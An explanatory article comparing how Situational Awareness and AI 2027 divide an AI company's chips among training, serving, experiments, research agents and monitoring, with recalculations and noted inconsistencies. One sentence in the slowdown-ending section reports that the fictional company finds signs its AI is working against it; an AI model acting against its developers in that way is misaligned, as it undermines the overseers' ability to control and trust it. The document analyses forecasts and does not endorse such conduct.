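# How AI scenario forecasts shift computing power from customers to automated AI research

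## The forecasts and how a company's computing power is divided

An AI company's computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity of the specialised chips it owns or rents. The company can use the same chips to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run AI models that do research internally. Since 2024, several forecasts have predicted that a leading company will shift much of its compute to AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), and that these agents will do AI research far faster than people can. The two most detailed forecasts are *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

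### The two forecasts

Aschenbrenner used to work on OpenAI's Superalignment team, and by the time he published he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He uses AGI to mean, roughly, AI that can do the work of an expert researcher or engineer at a computer. In the 165-page *Situational Awareness*, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argues that hundreds of millions of copies of such a system could do AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress (better methods for getting a capable model out of a given amount of compute) into a year or less. Superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than any human, would follow before the end of the decade. He says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

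*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote its content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. In the story, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027. This is an AI that can do the coding in AI research as well as the best human coders, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. In the "racing ending", where the company decides not to slow down, it has superintelligence by December 2027. The authors later added a note saying that 2027 was their single most likely year and their median dates were somewhat later.

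They have kept revising those dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for a related milestone, the Automated Coder, from late 2029 to mid 2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In a later update, the group judged that events were moving about 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

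The compute figures in *AI 2027* come from a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean was then a computer science student at Harvard and worked on the project part-time. Lifland recalled in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team did much of the compute forecast early and more or less carried it over into the scenario. Dean rates his estimates of how many chips the world will make, and who will get them, as uncertain but informed. He labels the section on how a company divides its chips among uses "a best guess not an informed forecast", the lowest rating in the supplement, and adds that it depends heavily on the fast progress the scenario assumes. The share of chips that goes to research agents comes from that section. Dean rates his later calculation of how many agents those chips could run as uncertain but informed.

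### Training, inference and the H100

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a company adjusts during training. Training begins with pre-training on a huge body of text, followed by post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the company adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

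Inference means running a model after training. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and makes one pass through its parameters for each token it generates, so the compute needed rises with the number of tokens. Serving twice as many customers, or running twice as many research agents at the same speed, takes roughly twice as many chips. Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used an average of 75,000 H100s to process about two trillion input and output tokens a day for its users.

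The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was the standard for this work in 2024. Companies own a mix of chips, so Dean converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e) based on processing performance. One H100 can do about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. AI Futures Project estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would finish that many operations in about 58 days (own calculation).

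The H100e unit fits training better than inference. A chip generating text has to keep fetching the model's parameters from memory, and the speed of the memory often limits how fast it can write. Dean therefore counts research agents using a second unit, based on how fast a chip moves data. He imagines that the leading company will have its own inference chip by 2027, equal to 100 H100s in processing but 200 in memory bandwidth. A company with many such chips could run more agents than you would expect from its H100e total.

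### The six uses

Dean sorts all of the leading company's chip use into six categories. The last column here adds the distinction between training and inference to his list.

| Use | What the chips do | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Build and improve the company's main models | Training |
| Synthetic data generation | Run existing models to write material for training new ones | Inference |
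| Research experiments | Test ideas for new architectures and training methods | Mostly training, often on a small scale |
| Research automation | Run AI models that help with research or do it themselves | Inference |
| External deployment | Run models for paying and free users | Inference |
| Monitoring | Run a cheaper model that checks what other models read and write | Inference |

"External deployment" means the same thing as serving compute. "Research automation" is the compute that runs the research agents, which are AI models, and the chips in the row above it are experiment compute.

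Four of the six rows are inference, but only one of them serves customers directly, so a company could truthfully say that most of its compute goes to inference while its users received a minority of it. The line between the first two rows is also less clear than it looks in the table, because a model in reinforcement learning has to write out its attempts before anyone can grade them. Producing synthetic data is similarly wasteful. Dean guesses that in 2024 OpenAI used its GPT-4o model to generate about sixteen tokens for every one that survived grading and filtering.

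Research automation was tiny at the start of his accounts. For 2024, he imagines employees with early access to OpenAI's newest reasoning models, each using perhaps 16 minutes of generated text a day. His rule of thumb for monitoring is that a model needing a tenth as much compute to run checks half of all tokens, so monitoring needs a twentieth of the compute that external deployment and research automation use together.

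### Why agents and experiments need separate chips

Research automation and research experiments should be counted separately, not as a single "research" budget, because computing power produces different results in each. A small invented example shows the difference.

Suppose a research agent has an idea for making training more efficient. Using a model with a trillion parameters, it generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning and code. A common rule of thumb puts inference at two operations per parameter per token, so this work takes 2 × 10^17 operations. To test the idea, the company trains a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (Dean uses the same rule), so the test takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations, 600 times as many as the agent's work. It would occupy one H100 at 40% of its rated speed for about three and a half days.

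If the company adds a second agent, it has two ideas by the end of the day but still only one chip to test them on. Past some point, adding agents does little more than lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested, unless the agents also choose their experiments better.

Much of the argument concerns that last condition. In the invented case, the agent could think for 60 million tokens before running it cost as much as the test, so the company would break even if that thinking prevented just one wasted experiment. In his chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner treats research effort and experiment compute as complementary inputs, and he concedes that millions of agents might spend their time "sitting around waiting for their jobs to finish". He calls this probably the most important bottleneck, but argues that agents with better intuitions and fewer bugs would get at least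 ten times as much out of each unit of compute. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives experiments about four times as much compute as it gives the agents in June 2027.

### Three things a shift can mean

In both forecasts, compute moves towards research. "Moving" can describe at least three different events, and what customers lose depends on which one happens.

A made-up company has a million H100e and, for simplicity, only two uses for them. It assigns 400,000 to serving and 600,000 to research. Over the next year, its fleet doubles to two million.

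| What the company does | Serving afterwards (H100e) | Serving's share afterwards | Research afterwards (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes chips away from customers | 300,000 | 15% | 1,700,000 |
| Gives every new chip to research | 400,000 | 20% | 1,600,000 |
| Lowers serving's share while its amount grows | 600,000 | 30% | 1,400,000 |
| For comparison: keeps the old shares | 800,000 | 40% | 1,200,000 |

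Serving's share falls from 40% in each of the first three rows, but the change in customers' chips ranges from a loss of a quarter to a gain of half. The fall in share alone is therefore not enough to tell whether customers have lost or gained chips. The difference is much smaller for the researchers, whose fleet is only about a fifth larger in the first row than in the third. Most of their gain comes from the doubling of the company's total chips, which would have given them twice as many even with the old shares.

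Customers in the third row still have less compute than they would have had at a constant share, 600,000 H100e instead of 800,000. Whether this counts as compute taken from them depends on the baseline, so a forecast should state which baseline it uses.

The amount of computing power used to serve customers grows whenever its new share, multiplied by the growth factor of the company's total computing power, exceeds its old share. If the total doubles, the share can fall from 40% to 20% without reducing the amount. Dean projects that the leading company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the share could fall from 40% to just under 12% within a year and the amount would stay the same (own calculation).

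His own forecast for serving, taken over the whole period, is of the third kind. He has external deployment growing from 75,000 H100s in 2024 to two million in 2027 while its share declines. For training runs he describes something closer to the second: at one point in 2027 he expects their compute to stay constant, with new chips going first to research agents and experiments. (The figures in his table do let training grow by about two-fifths between the first quarter of 2027 and the last, so "constant" is loose.)

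The open questions are what share of its compute a company would give to research agents and their experiments, when it would do so, and how much this would change the pace of research. AI Futures Project measures that pace with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on AI software in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier takes into account how long experiments take, so a company cannot raise it indefinitely just by adding agents.

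Dean's forecast gives a fuller breakdown of computing power than Aschenbrenner's, with a table that covers every use in every period. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner estimates how many automated researchers a fleet of chips could run. He sets aside half the chips for experiments and does not account for customer use.

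## AI 2027's division of compute from 2024 to 2027

Dean divides the leading company's compute among the six uses in seven periods: each year from 2024 to 2026, then each quarter of 2027. For illustration, he assumes that OpenAI stays in the lead. The first row of his table gives the company's average compute during each period, which for 2024 is well below the 460,000 H100s he thinks OpenAI had by December.

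| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 (racing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (H100e) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data generation | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
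| Research agents | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

The columns for the second and third quarters of 2027 add up to 99% because of rounding. The last column applies only to the racing ending.

The percentages come from the part of the supplement that Dean calls a best guess, not an informed forecast, while the totals rest on his better-informed chip estimates. AI Futures Project wrote that its forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extends existing trends, and that events in 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. No share in the table changes by more than five percentage points between 2024 and 2026. Nearly all the change is in the four columns for 2027, the period AI Futures Project was least sure about.

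### The reason for each row

The leading company's total grows because Dean projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and that the company's share of it will rise from about 5% in 2024 to about 20% in 2027. He takes the starting figure of 250,000 from reports of OpenAI's costs. He is unsure which company will lead, and suggests reading "the leading AI company" as any of the top one to three.

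AI 2027 assigns 40% of OpenAI's 2024 compute to training runs. Dean thinks OpenAI spent about 60% of this on pre-training and the rest on reinforcement learning, mainly to improve reasoning and agentic ability. He finds this consistent with one pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months, plus reinforcement learning on 100,000 for two and a half months. Those two jobs would use an average of about 54,000 H100s over the year, whereas 40% of the 250,000 total is 100,000 (own calculation). His example therefore accounts for little more than half of the training compute, which makes the 40% a rougher estimate than it appears.

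The training share drops in 2027 because the company stops large pre-training runs. It trains its big model in 2026 and spends the next year improving it through post-training. Dean expects the company to leave the post-training work largely as it is, partly because copying the model's parameters to more data centres would be a security risk. In the story, China steals the parameters of OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in February 2027.

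For synthetic data, Dean's 20% comes to 50,000 H100s in 2024. He guesses that OpenAI used them to run GPT-4o and a larger model reportedly called Orion, and got about 35 trillion tokens of training material out of the two, perhaps for its reasoning models o1 and o3. More post-training needs more of this material, so he expects the share to reach about 30% in 2027. In the table it peaks at 27% in the first quarter and then falls back to 22%, a retreat he does not explain. The story puts more weight on this use than the table does. In March 2027 OpenBrain has three huge data centres producing synthetic data and two updating the model, yet in Dean's column for that quarter training has the slightly larger share. (The story does not give the size of the data centres.)

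Experiments begin at 4% of compute, or 10,000 H100s, which Dean considers enough for a range of small and large tests. He raises the share steeply in 2027 because he expects AI to do more and more of the research labour. Once labour is plentiful, progress depends more on how many ideas the company can test. He estimates that experiments will use more than 2 × 10^28 operations over 2027, equivalent to a thousand GPT-4 training runs (own calculation).

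Research agents' share of compute starts with employees' early access to models in 2024. Dean expects each employee to run more copies as the models improve. He also expects scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps, to become more elaborate and use more tokens per task. The share reaches 6% in the first quarter of 2027, when the company pushes to automate its research with expensive models, and stays there.

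Serving is the only row that Dean could check against a public figure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2024 that the company was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean assumes that output tripled by the middle of the year and then quadrupled with the release of the o1 models, and that users sent in about as many tokens as they got back. The result roughly matches the two trillion tokens a day he had calculated from his estimate of chips, but this only weakly supports his estimate because the twelvefold growth is an assumption. For later years, Dean expects the company to prioritize internal work and to delay releasing its best models in 2027 because they have become so useful for its own research. His 30% for serving in 2025 may be too low, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its compute that year roughly evenly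 between research and development and inference for its products.

Dean's rule sets monitoring compute at a twentieth of what serving and research agents use together. The rule fits the first three columns, but for 2027 it gives a little over 1% of the company's compute in each of the first three quarters and just under 1% in the fourth, whereas he has 3% and then 4% (own calculation). At the end of 2027, 4% is 600,000 H100e, two-thirds as much as all the research agents get, and the rule accounts for less than a quarter of it.

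### Where the percentage points go

Between 2024 and the last quarter of 2027, the shares of compute used for serving and training each fall by 20 percentage points. Experiments gain 31 of those 40 points, research agents only five, and synthetic data and monitoring two each. The changes do not all happen at the same time, as this breakdown in percentage points shows (own calculation).

| Use | 2024 to 2026 | 2026 to Q1 2027 | Q1 to Q4 2027 | Whole period |
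|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 0 | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Serving | −5 | −8 | −7 | −20 |
| Synthetic data generation | 0 | +7 | −5 | +2 |
| Research experiments | +2 | +8 | +21 | +31 |
| Research agents | +3 | +2 | 0 | +5 |
| Monitoring | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

In AI 2027, the agents' share of compute rises slightly more than the experiments' share up to 2026, and both increases come entirely from serving. Early in 2027, the training and serving shares drop sharply, and synthetic data and experiments gain about equally as a result. During the rest of 2027, the agents' share stays the same, while the experiments' share rises another 21 percentage points, partly from compute previously used for synthetic data.

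The 20-point fall in training's share comes entirely from pre-training. In Dean's table, pre-training falls from 60% of training compute in 2024 to 5% at the end of 2027, or from 24% of all the company's compute to 1%. Post-training rises from 16% to 19% of all compute (own calculation). Most of the room for experiments therefore comes from the decisions to stop pre-training new models from scratch and to let serving grow more slowly than the company's stock of chips. If the company still wanted a new large pre-training run in 2027, it would have to find the chips elsewhere, and Dean's table shows few obvious sources.

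In Dean's table, the share of compute spent on running models (synthetic data, research agents, serving and monitoring) falls from 56% in 2024 to 45% at the end of 2027 (own calculation), even though the company is full of AI agents by then. The true figures are higher in both years, because Dean counts the text generated in reinforcement learning under training. Still, the largest single use at the end of 2027 is experiments, which are mostly training.

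In AI 2027, the research agents displace human labour and make it worthwhile to run many more experiments, but they run on a small part of OpenBrain's chips. If OpenBrain switched off all of them in the last quarter of 2027 and gave their chips to customers, the share of its compute that serves customers would rise only from 13% to 19%. It is therefore misleading to describe the forecast as a transfer of compute from customers to research agents.

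### Why the agents stop at 6%

Dean's reason for the limit is that a larger share would leave the company with plenty of research labour but too little compute for experiments. He does not calculate the best division or explain why he chose 6% rather than, say, 4% or 10%.

Dean's figures show how strongly he favours experiments at the margin. If OpenBrain moved six percentage points of its compute from experiments to agents in the last quarter of 2027, the agents would have twice as many chips, while the experiments' share would fall from 35% to 29%, a loss of about a sixth. Dean's division is better only if doubling the agents' chips is worth less to the company than that sixth of its experiments. This is plausible if most agents are already waiting for results, but less so if extra thinking lets the company choose better experiments and get more out of each one, as Aschenbrenner argues.

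In 2024 the company has four times as much compute for experiments as for agents. The ratio falls to one and a half in 2026, because compute for agents is growing faster, and climbs to almost six by the end of 2027 (own calculation). Dean thus treats AI labour as scarce before 2027 and plentiful from then on.

Even at a constant share, the compute for agents more than doubles during 2027 because the company's total compute does. Dean also expects the agents to become more capable while the models that run them shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion, so each chip does more research work. He therefore has little reason to raise the agents' share. The same reasoning appears in AI Futures Project's story, where OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder in March 2027. This large new workforce speeds up algorithmic progress by "only" a factor of four, because of bottlenecks and diminishing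 returns to coding labour.

The argument depends on progress being as fast as it is in the scenario. If the agents of 2027 were slower, more expensive or less able to work without supervision, research labour would remain scarce, and the reason for stopping at 6% would no longer apply. A company might then sensibly give its agents a larger share of compute than Dean does, even though each agent achieved less.

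### From shares to chips

This table shows each share in thousands of H100e, calculated by multiplying the share by the total for the period. The last column compares the end of 2027 with 2024 (own calculation).

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 (racing) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 2,100 | 2,430 | 2,640 | 3,000 | 30-fold |
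| Synthetic data generation | 50 | 200 | 800 | 1,890 | 2,070 | 2,640 | 3,300 | 66-fold |
| Research experiments | 10 | 50 | 240 | 980 | 1,890 | 3,360 | 5,250 | 525-fold |
| Research agents | 2.5 | 30 | 160 | 420 | 540 | 720 | 900 | 360-fold |
| Serving | 82.5 | 300 | 1,120 | 1,400 | 1,710 | 2,160 | 1,950 | 24-fold |
| Monitoring | 5 | 20 | 80 | 210 | 270 | 360 | 600 | 120-fold |

The company's total compute grows 60-fold over the same period. Serving grows the least of the six uses but still ends up with about 24 times as many chips as in 2024. The company adds eight million H100e between the first and last quarters of 2027. A little over half go to experiments, 7% to serving and 6% to research agents.

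Compute for serving customers falls only once, from about 2.16 million H100e in the third quarter of 2027 to about 1.95 million in the fourth. This drop of roughly a tenth is too large to come from rounding the percentages. Even if the third-quarter share of 18% were really 17.5% and the fourth-quarter share of 13% were really 13.5%, compute for customers would still fall. The drop does depend on the scenario's racing ending and on Dean's choice of 13%. At 14.4%, compute for customers would have stayed level.

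Pre-training is the other use that loses chips. It grows from about 60,000 H100e in 2024 to 640,000 in 2026, then falls to 210,000 in the first quarter of 2027 and 150,000 in the last. Post-training gains far more chips than pre-training loses, so total training compute never declines.

Dean later calculates how many agents the company can run, and rounds the agents' compute to 400,000, 600,000, 800,000 and 1 million H100e for the four quarters of 2027. The exact products from the table are 420,000, 540,000, 720,000 and 900,000. The rounding overstates the agents' compute by about a tenth in the last three quarters, but this error is small compared with the uncertainty about the 6%.

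### Figures that do not match

Dean's summary at the top of the supplement differs in part from the table. He writes that training runs and external deployment take up smaller shares, "(20%)", by the end of the period. That is right for training, but external deployment ends at 13% in the table. The summary's 35% for experiments comes from the last quarter of 2027, while its 20% for external deployment matches the first quarter.

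Customers lose chips only if serving's share is 13%, as in the table, rather than 20%, as in the summary. With 20% of 15 million H100e, serving would have 3 million at the end of 2027 and would never have declined. The extra 1 million is more than the research agents' entire compute. The table is probably more reliable, because Dean gives serving 2 million H100s in 2027, which is about 13% of the total. The summary's figures also leave no room for monitoring, since 20% each for training, serving and synthetic data, 35% for experiments and at least 5% for agents already add up to 100%.

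The starting figures are also inconsistent. Dean writes that research agents used an average of 1,000 H100s in 2024, but a 1% share of the company's 250,000 would be 2,500. The lower figure would be a 0.4% share. The difference of 1,500 chips is trivial, but using the lower figure raises the growth in the agents' compute by the end of 2027 from 360-fold to 900-fold, which makes agents the fastest-growing use instead of experiments. Which of the two grows faster therefore depends on a rough guess about a very small number. The gains in share, 31 percentage points for experiments and five for agents, barely change.

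AI 2027 puts serving's share of compute in 2024 at "roughly 30%", or 75,000 H100s, in the text but at 33% in the table, which would be 82,500 H100s. Serving grows 26-fold from the lower figure and 24-fold from the higher one.

These slips may have gone uncorrected because little in the story depended on them. Lifland, who wrote much of the scenario, told AXRP that the team could adjust the compute numbers after writing the story and that this generally would not make a very large difference. Moving the date of superintelligence by a year or two would have required extensive rewriting. This suggests that the division of compute illustrates the story's pace more than it determines it.

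### The slowdown ending and later scenarios

In the story's other ending, OpenBrain slows down in late 2027 after finding signs that its AI is working against it. Dean's table has no column for this ending, but it also divides the company's internal work (synthetic data, experiments and research agents taken together) between capabilities and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment gets 5% of this work in 2024 and 3% from 2026 onwards. Dean writes in a footnote that "in the slowdown ending this spikes", but does not give the size of the spike. The footnote's position suggests that "this" refers to the alignment share.

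Alignment's 3% share is small, but it would still be about 280,000 H100e at the end of 2027 in the racing ending, compared with about 3,000 in 2024 (own calculation). If the company raised the share to 30% and changed nothing else, alignment would have 2.8 million H100e, more than serving has in that quarter. Lifland described the slowdown to AXRP as a switch to a safer way of building AI, after which development continues much as before, with only a few months of lead to use. In the slowdown ending, the leading American company also merges with its former rivals, according to a summary by forum user StanislavKrym in *StanislavKrym's Shortform*. Dean's percentages, if they still applied, would then apply to a much larger stock of chips.

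Later scenarios have reused Dean's work on chip production but not the division of compute by use. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in the AI economy by Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues (2026), draws heavily on his forecast of the world's total compute. Juijn and colleagues expect slower growth than he did, mainly because of limits on the machines that make advanced chips. They forecast a world supply of around 370 gigawatts of data-centre power in 2031, compared with 435 gigawatts by 2030 in the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast. Their compute forecast divides the supply by region: around 5% for Europe, 15% for China, 11% for other countries and slightly less than 70% for the United States. It does not break down how a company uses its chips.

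Juijn and colleagues write that the forecast they borrowed does not presuppose AI Futures Project's other predictions about AI progress. Dean agrees about the part they use, calling his work on chip production and ownership relatively independent of the story. His division of compute by use does depend on the story, so a scenario with slower AI progress can keep his count of the world's chips but would need new estimates of the share going to each use.

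In July 2026, AI Futures Project published a second large scenario, *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the governments of the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe the central measure as a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The scenario's announcement gives no breakdown of compute within a company and does not mention the 2025 shares.

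Those shares would fit AI Futures Project's plan badly in any case. Readers discussing its announcement pointed out that the plan deliberately slows algorithmic progress, and one observed that most of the remaining improvement in AI comes from additional compute. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain moves its chips to experiments because it wants algorithmic progress as fast as possible. A company under the plan would have far less reason to give experiments 35% of its compute, and might have more to spare for customers.

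## From a share of chips to a number of researchers

Forecasters turn a share of a company's chips into a number of researchers in two steps. They work out how many tokens a second the chips can generate, then divide by the number of tokens a second that they count as one person's thinking:

researchers = (total chips × agents' share × tokens per chip per second) ÷ tokens per person per second

Aschenbrenner assigns half of the chips to research agents and Dean assigns them 6%, yet by the end of 2027 Dean's chips generate more tokens. The last term in the formula, the number of tokens equivalent to one person's work, is the least certain. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that both men set it much too low.

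### Half a fleet at API prices

The calculation in *Situational Awareness* is in a footnote and starts from the cost of running chips. Aschenbrenner expects fleets of tens of millions of A100-equivalents by 2027, each costing about $1 an hour (the A100 is the Nvidia chip that came before the H100). In 2024, OpenAI charged outside developers about $0.03 for 1,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. He assumes that a dollar spent on running a chip yields the same number. The fleet then generates about a trillion tokens an hour, which implies about 30 million A100-equivalents (own calculation).

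He supposes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. He calls this a rough order of magnitude and invites readers to consider their own internal monologue. A trillion divided by 6,000 is 167 million, which he rounds to 200 million people working day and night. He reserves half of the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents". Without the rounding, the figure would be 83 million.

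The implied share for research agents is therefore 50%. Aschenbrenner does not derive this share, give shares by date, or say whether one company owns the whole fleet. The number of researchers is proportional to the share, so the same method would give 10 million researchers with Dean's 6%.

Aschenbrenner's boldest assumption about hardware is that a token from the best model of 2027 will cost about as much as one from the best model of 2024. More capable models are usually larger and therefore cost more to run. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how large a model should be for a given amount of training, size grows with the square root of training compute. Aschenbrenner argues that about half of the growth in effective training compute comes from better algorithms, and that if these also make models cheaper to run, the savings will offset the cost of the larger size. He concedes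 that improvements in training do not always carry over to inference.

This assumption has held up well so far. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses a price of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025. Aschenbrenner's figure of $0.03 per thousand tokens equals $30 per million, so he was too cautious on this point.

### How memory limits the agents in AI 2027

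Dean starts from hardware, especially how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. The chip can fetch the model's parameters once and use them to write one token for each of many agents, which together form a batch. But each agent also needs its own cache, a store of intermediate results for the text it has read and written, and the chip has to fetch every cache separately.

For early 2027, Dean assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters. He starts from an estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o and multiplies by the square root of 1,000, because he expects a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-4 had. That gives about 6 trillion, so he has rounded up generously (own calculation). His imagined inference chip has 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory and can move 720 TB a second. The steps for one chip are as follows:

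1. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 5 TB. Dean sets aside another 1.8 TB for miscellaneous purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches.
2. An agent with 20,000 tokens of text in view needs a cache of 25 gigabytes (GB).
3. The chip therefore has room for 440 agents.
4. To write one token for each of them, it reads 5 TB of parameters and 11 TB of caches. At 720 TB a second it can do this 45 times a second.

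A thousand such chips would run 440,000 agents at 45 tokens a second each. The company could instead spread each model over ten chips and have it serve only ten agents. The ten chips would read 5.3 TB per token at a combined 7,200 TB a second, so each agent would write 1,350 tokens a second. The thousand chips would then run only 1,000 agents. Each agent would be 30 times faster, but total output would fall to about a fifteenth (own calculation), because the chips would spend nearly all their time fetching parameters for so few agents.

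Dean guesses that the company will value speed and the number of copies about equally, and picks points between these extremes. The bottom row multiplies his number of copies by their speed (own calculation).

| | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 (racing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference chips for agents | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Model size (parameters) | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |
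| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Total tokens per second | 69 million | 116 million | 180 million | 258 million |

The figures for the first quarter match an arrangement in which four chips share one model and serve 300 agents. The chips read 12.5 TB per token at 2,880 TB a second, which gives 230 tokens a second (own calculation). Compared with the most crowded arrangement, the agents run five times as fast and the company loses only about an eighth of its total output. Further gains in speed reduce output much more once the batches get small.

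Aschenbrenner also trades copies for speed, using a rule of thumb from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who estimated that a company could replace k³ copies of a model with one copy running k² times as fast. With k at about 5, Aschenbrenner goes from 100 million researchers to about a million, each working at 100 times human speed. This leaves total output unchanged, but under the rule it should fall by four-fifths. He mistakenly treats 100 million as the number of copies, when it is the number of people whose work they would match. If his copies already run at five times human speed, as he supposes, there are only 20 million of them. The rule then gives 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, which would do the work of 20 million people (own calculation). He expects the agents to make up such losses quickly by finding ways to run models 10 or 100 times faster.

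### What the memory calculation leaves out

Between the first and last quarters of 2027, total output in Dean's table grows 3.7-fold. More chips account for a factor of 2.5, so shrinking the model to a fifth of its size accounts for only a factor of 1.5. The caches seem to limit the gain. His last column is consistent with six chips serving 360 agents and reading 1 TB of parameters and 9 TB of caches for each token (own calculation). Once the model is small, the chips spend most of their time reading caches.

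The result therefore depends heavily on Dean's figure of 20,000 tokens per agent, which he took from typical use of OpenAI's models in early 2025. An agent working through a large codebase may need far more. With 100,000 tokens per agent, each cache would be 125 GB, and total output at the end of 2027 would fall to less than a quarter of his figure unless the company also shrank the caches (own calculation). Epoch AI also notes that long texts make memory bandwidth the usual bottleneck and that its estimate does not model this directly.

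In one note, Dean lists the chip's memory as 360 stacks of 24 GB each, which comes to 8.6 TB instead of 17.8 TB. That would hold only 73 agents instead of 440. The 24 is probably a mistake for 48, since his figures for Nvidia's 2027 chip imply 48 GB for a stack of that height.

Memory bandwidth is one of four limits that *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses to model the tradeoff between cost per token and speed. The others are arithmetic, the bandwidth of the network between chips, and latency (the delay each step adds). Dean assumes that the network is fast enough and says his curves do not fully account for communication between chips. He does not check whether arithmetic is a limit.

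At two operations per parameter per token, Dean's output for the first quarter would need about 3.5 × 10^17 operations a second from each chip. The chip equals 100 H100s, which is 10^17 operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision and perhaps 4 × 10^17 at the 4-bit precision he assumes. The agents would have to use 86% of the chip's theoretical maximum at 4-bit precision (own calculation). Epoch AI assumes that companies achieve between 5% and 30% when they run models. Even at 30%, Dean's first-quarter output would be almost three times too high. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many now do, would need fewer operations. By the fourth quarter the model is much smaller and the agents need only 26% of the maximum, which is high but within Epoch AI's range.

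The summary at the top of Dean's supplement gives higher figures than his table. It describes a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 500 words a second, or 50 times as fast as a human. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 2.6 times as many tokens as the table's 600,000 copies would produce at 430 tokens a second each (own calculation). The table shows averages for the quarter and the summary describes its end, but a few weeks of growth would not explain such a large gap. The table is the better guide because Dean shows how he derived it.

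### The two counts in one unit

Dean equates 500 words a second with 50 times human speed, which implies that a human thinks at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, a second. Elsewhere he equates about 230 tokens a second with roughly 20 times human speed, which implies about 11.5 tokens a second. Even rounded down to 10 tokens a second, his implied human speed is six times Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 tokens a minute, or 1.7 a second.

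The next table applies both measures to both forecasts (own calculation), counting Aschenbrenner's fleet as 30 million A100s and each A100 as a third of an H100.

| | *Situational Awareness*, 2027 | *AI 2027*, Q1 2027 | *AI 2027*, Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of chips | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| Agents' chips (H100e) | 5 million | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Tokens per second | 139 million | 69 million | 258 million |
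| Tokens per second per H100e | 28 | 173 | 258 |
| People, at 100 tokens a minute | 83 million | 41 million | 155 million |
| People, at 10 tokens a second | 14 million | 7 million | 26 million |

Measured in the same unit, Dean's workforce at the end of 2027 is almost twice as large as Aschenbrenner's, even though *AI 2027* has only 600,000 copies and *Situational Awareness* has 100 million. Each of Dean's copies does the work of about 260 people by Aschenbrenner's measure, or 43 by Dean's own.

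The two fleets are fairly similar in size. Aschenbrenner's 30 million A100s equal about 10 million H100e, and Dean's leading company averages 15 million H100e in the last quarter of 2027. Aschenbrenner gives the agents half of the fleet and Dean gives them 6%, so Aschenbrenner's agents have five times as many chips. But Dean gets nine times as many tokens out of each chip, so Dean's forecast has more workers.

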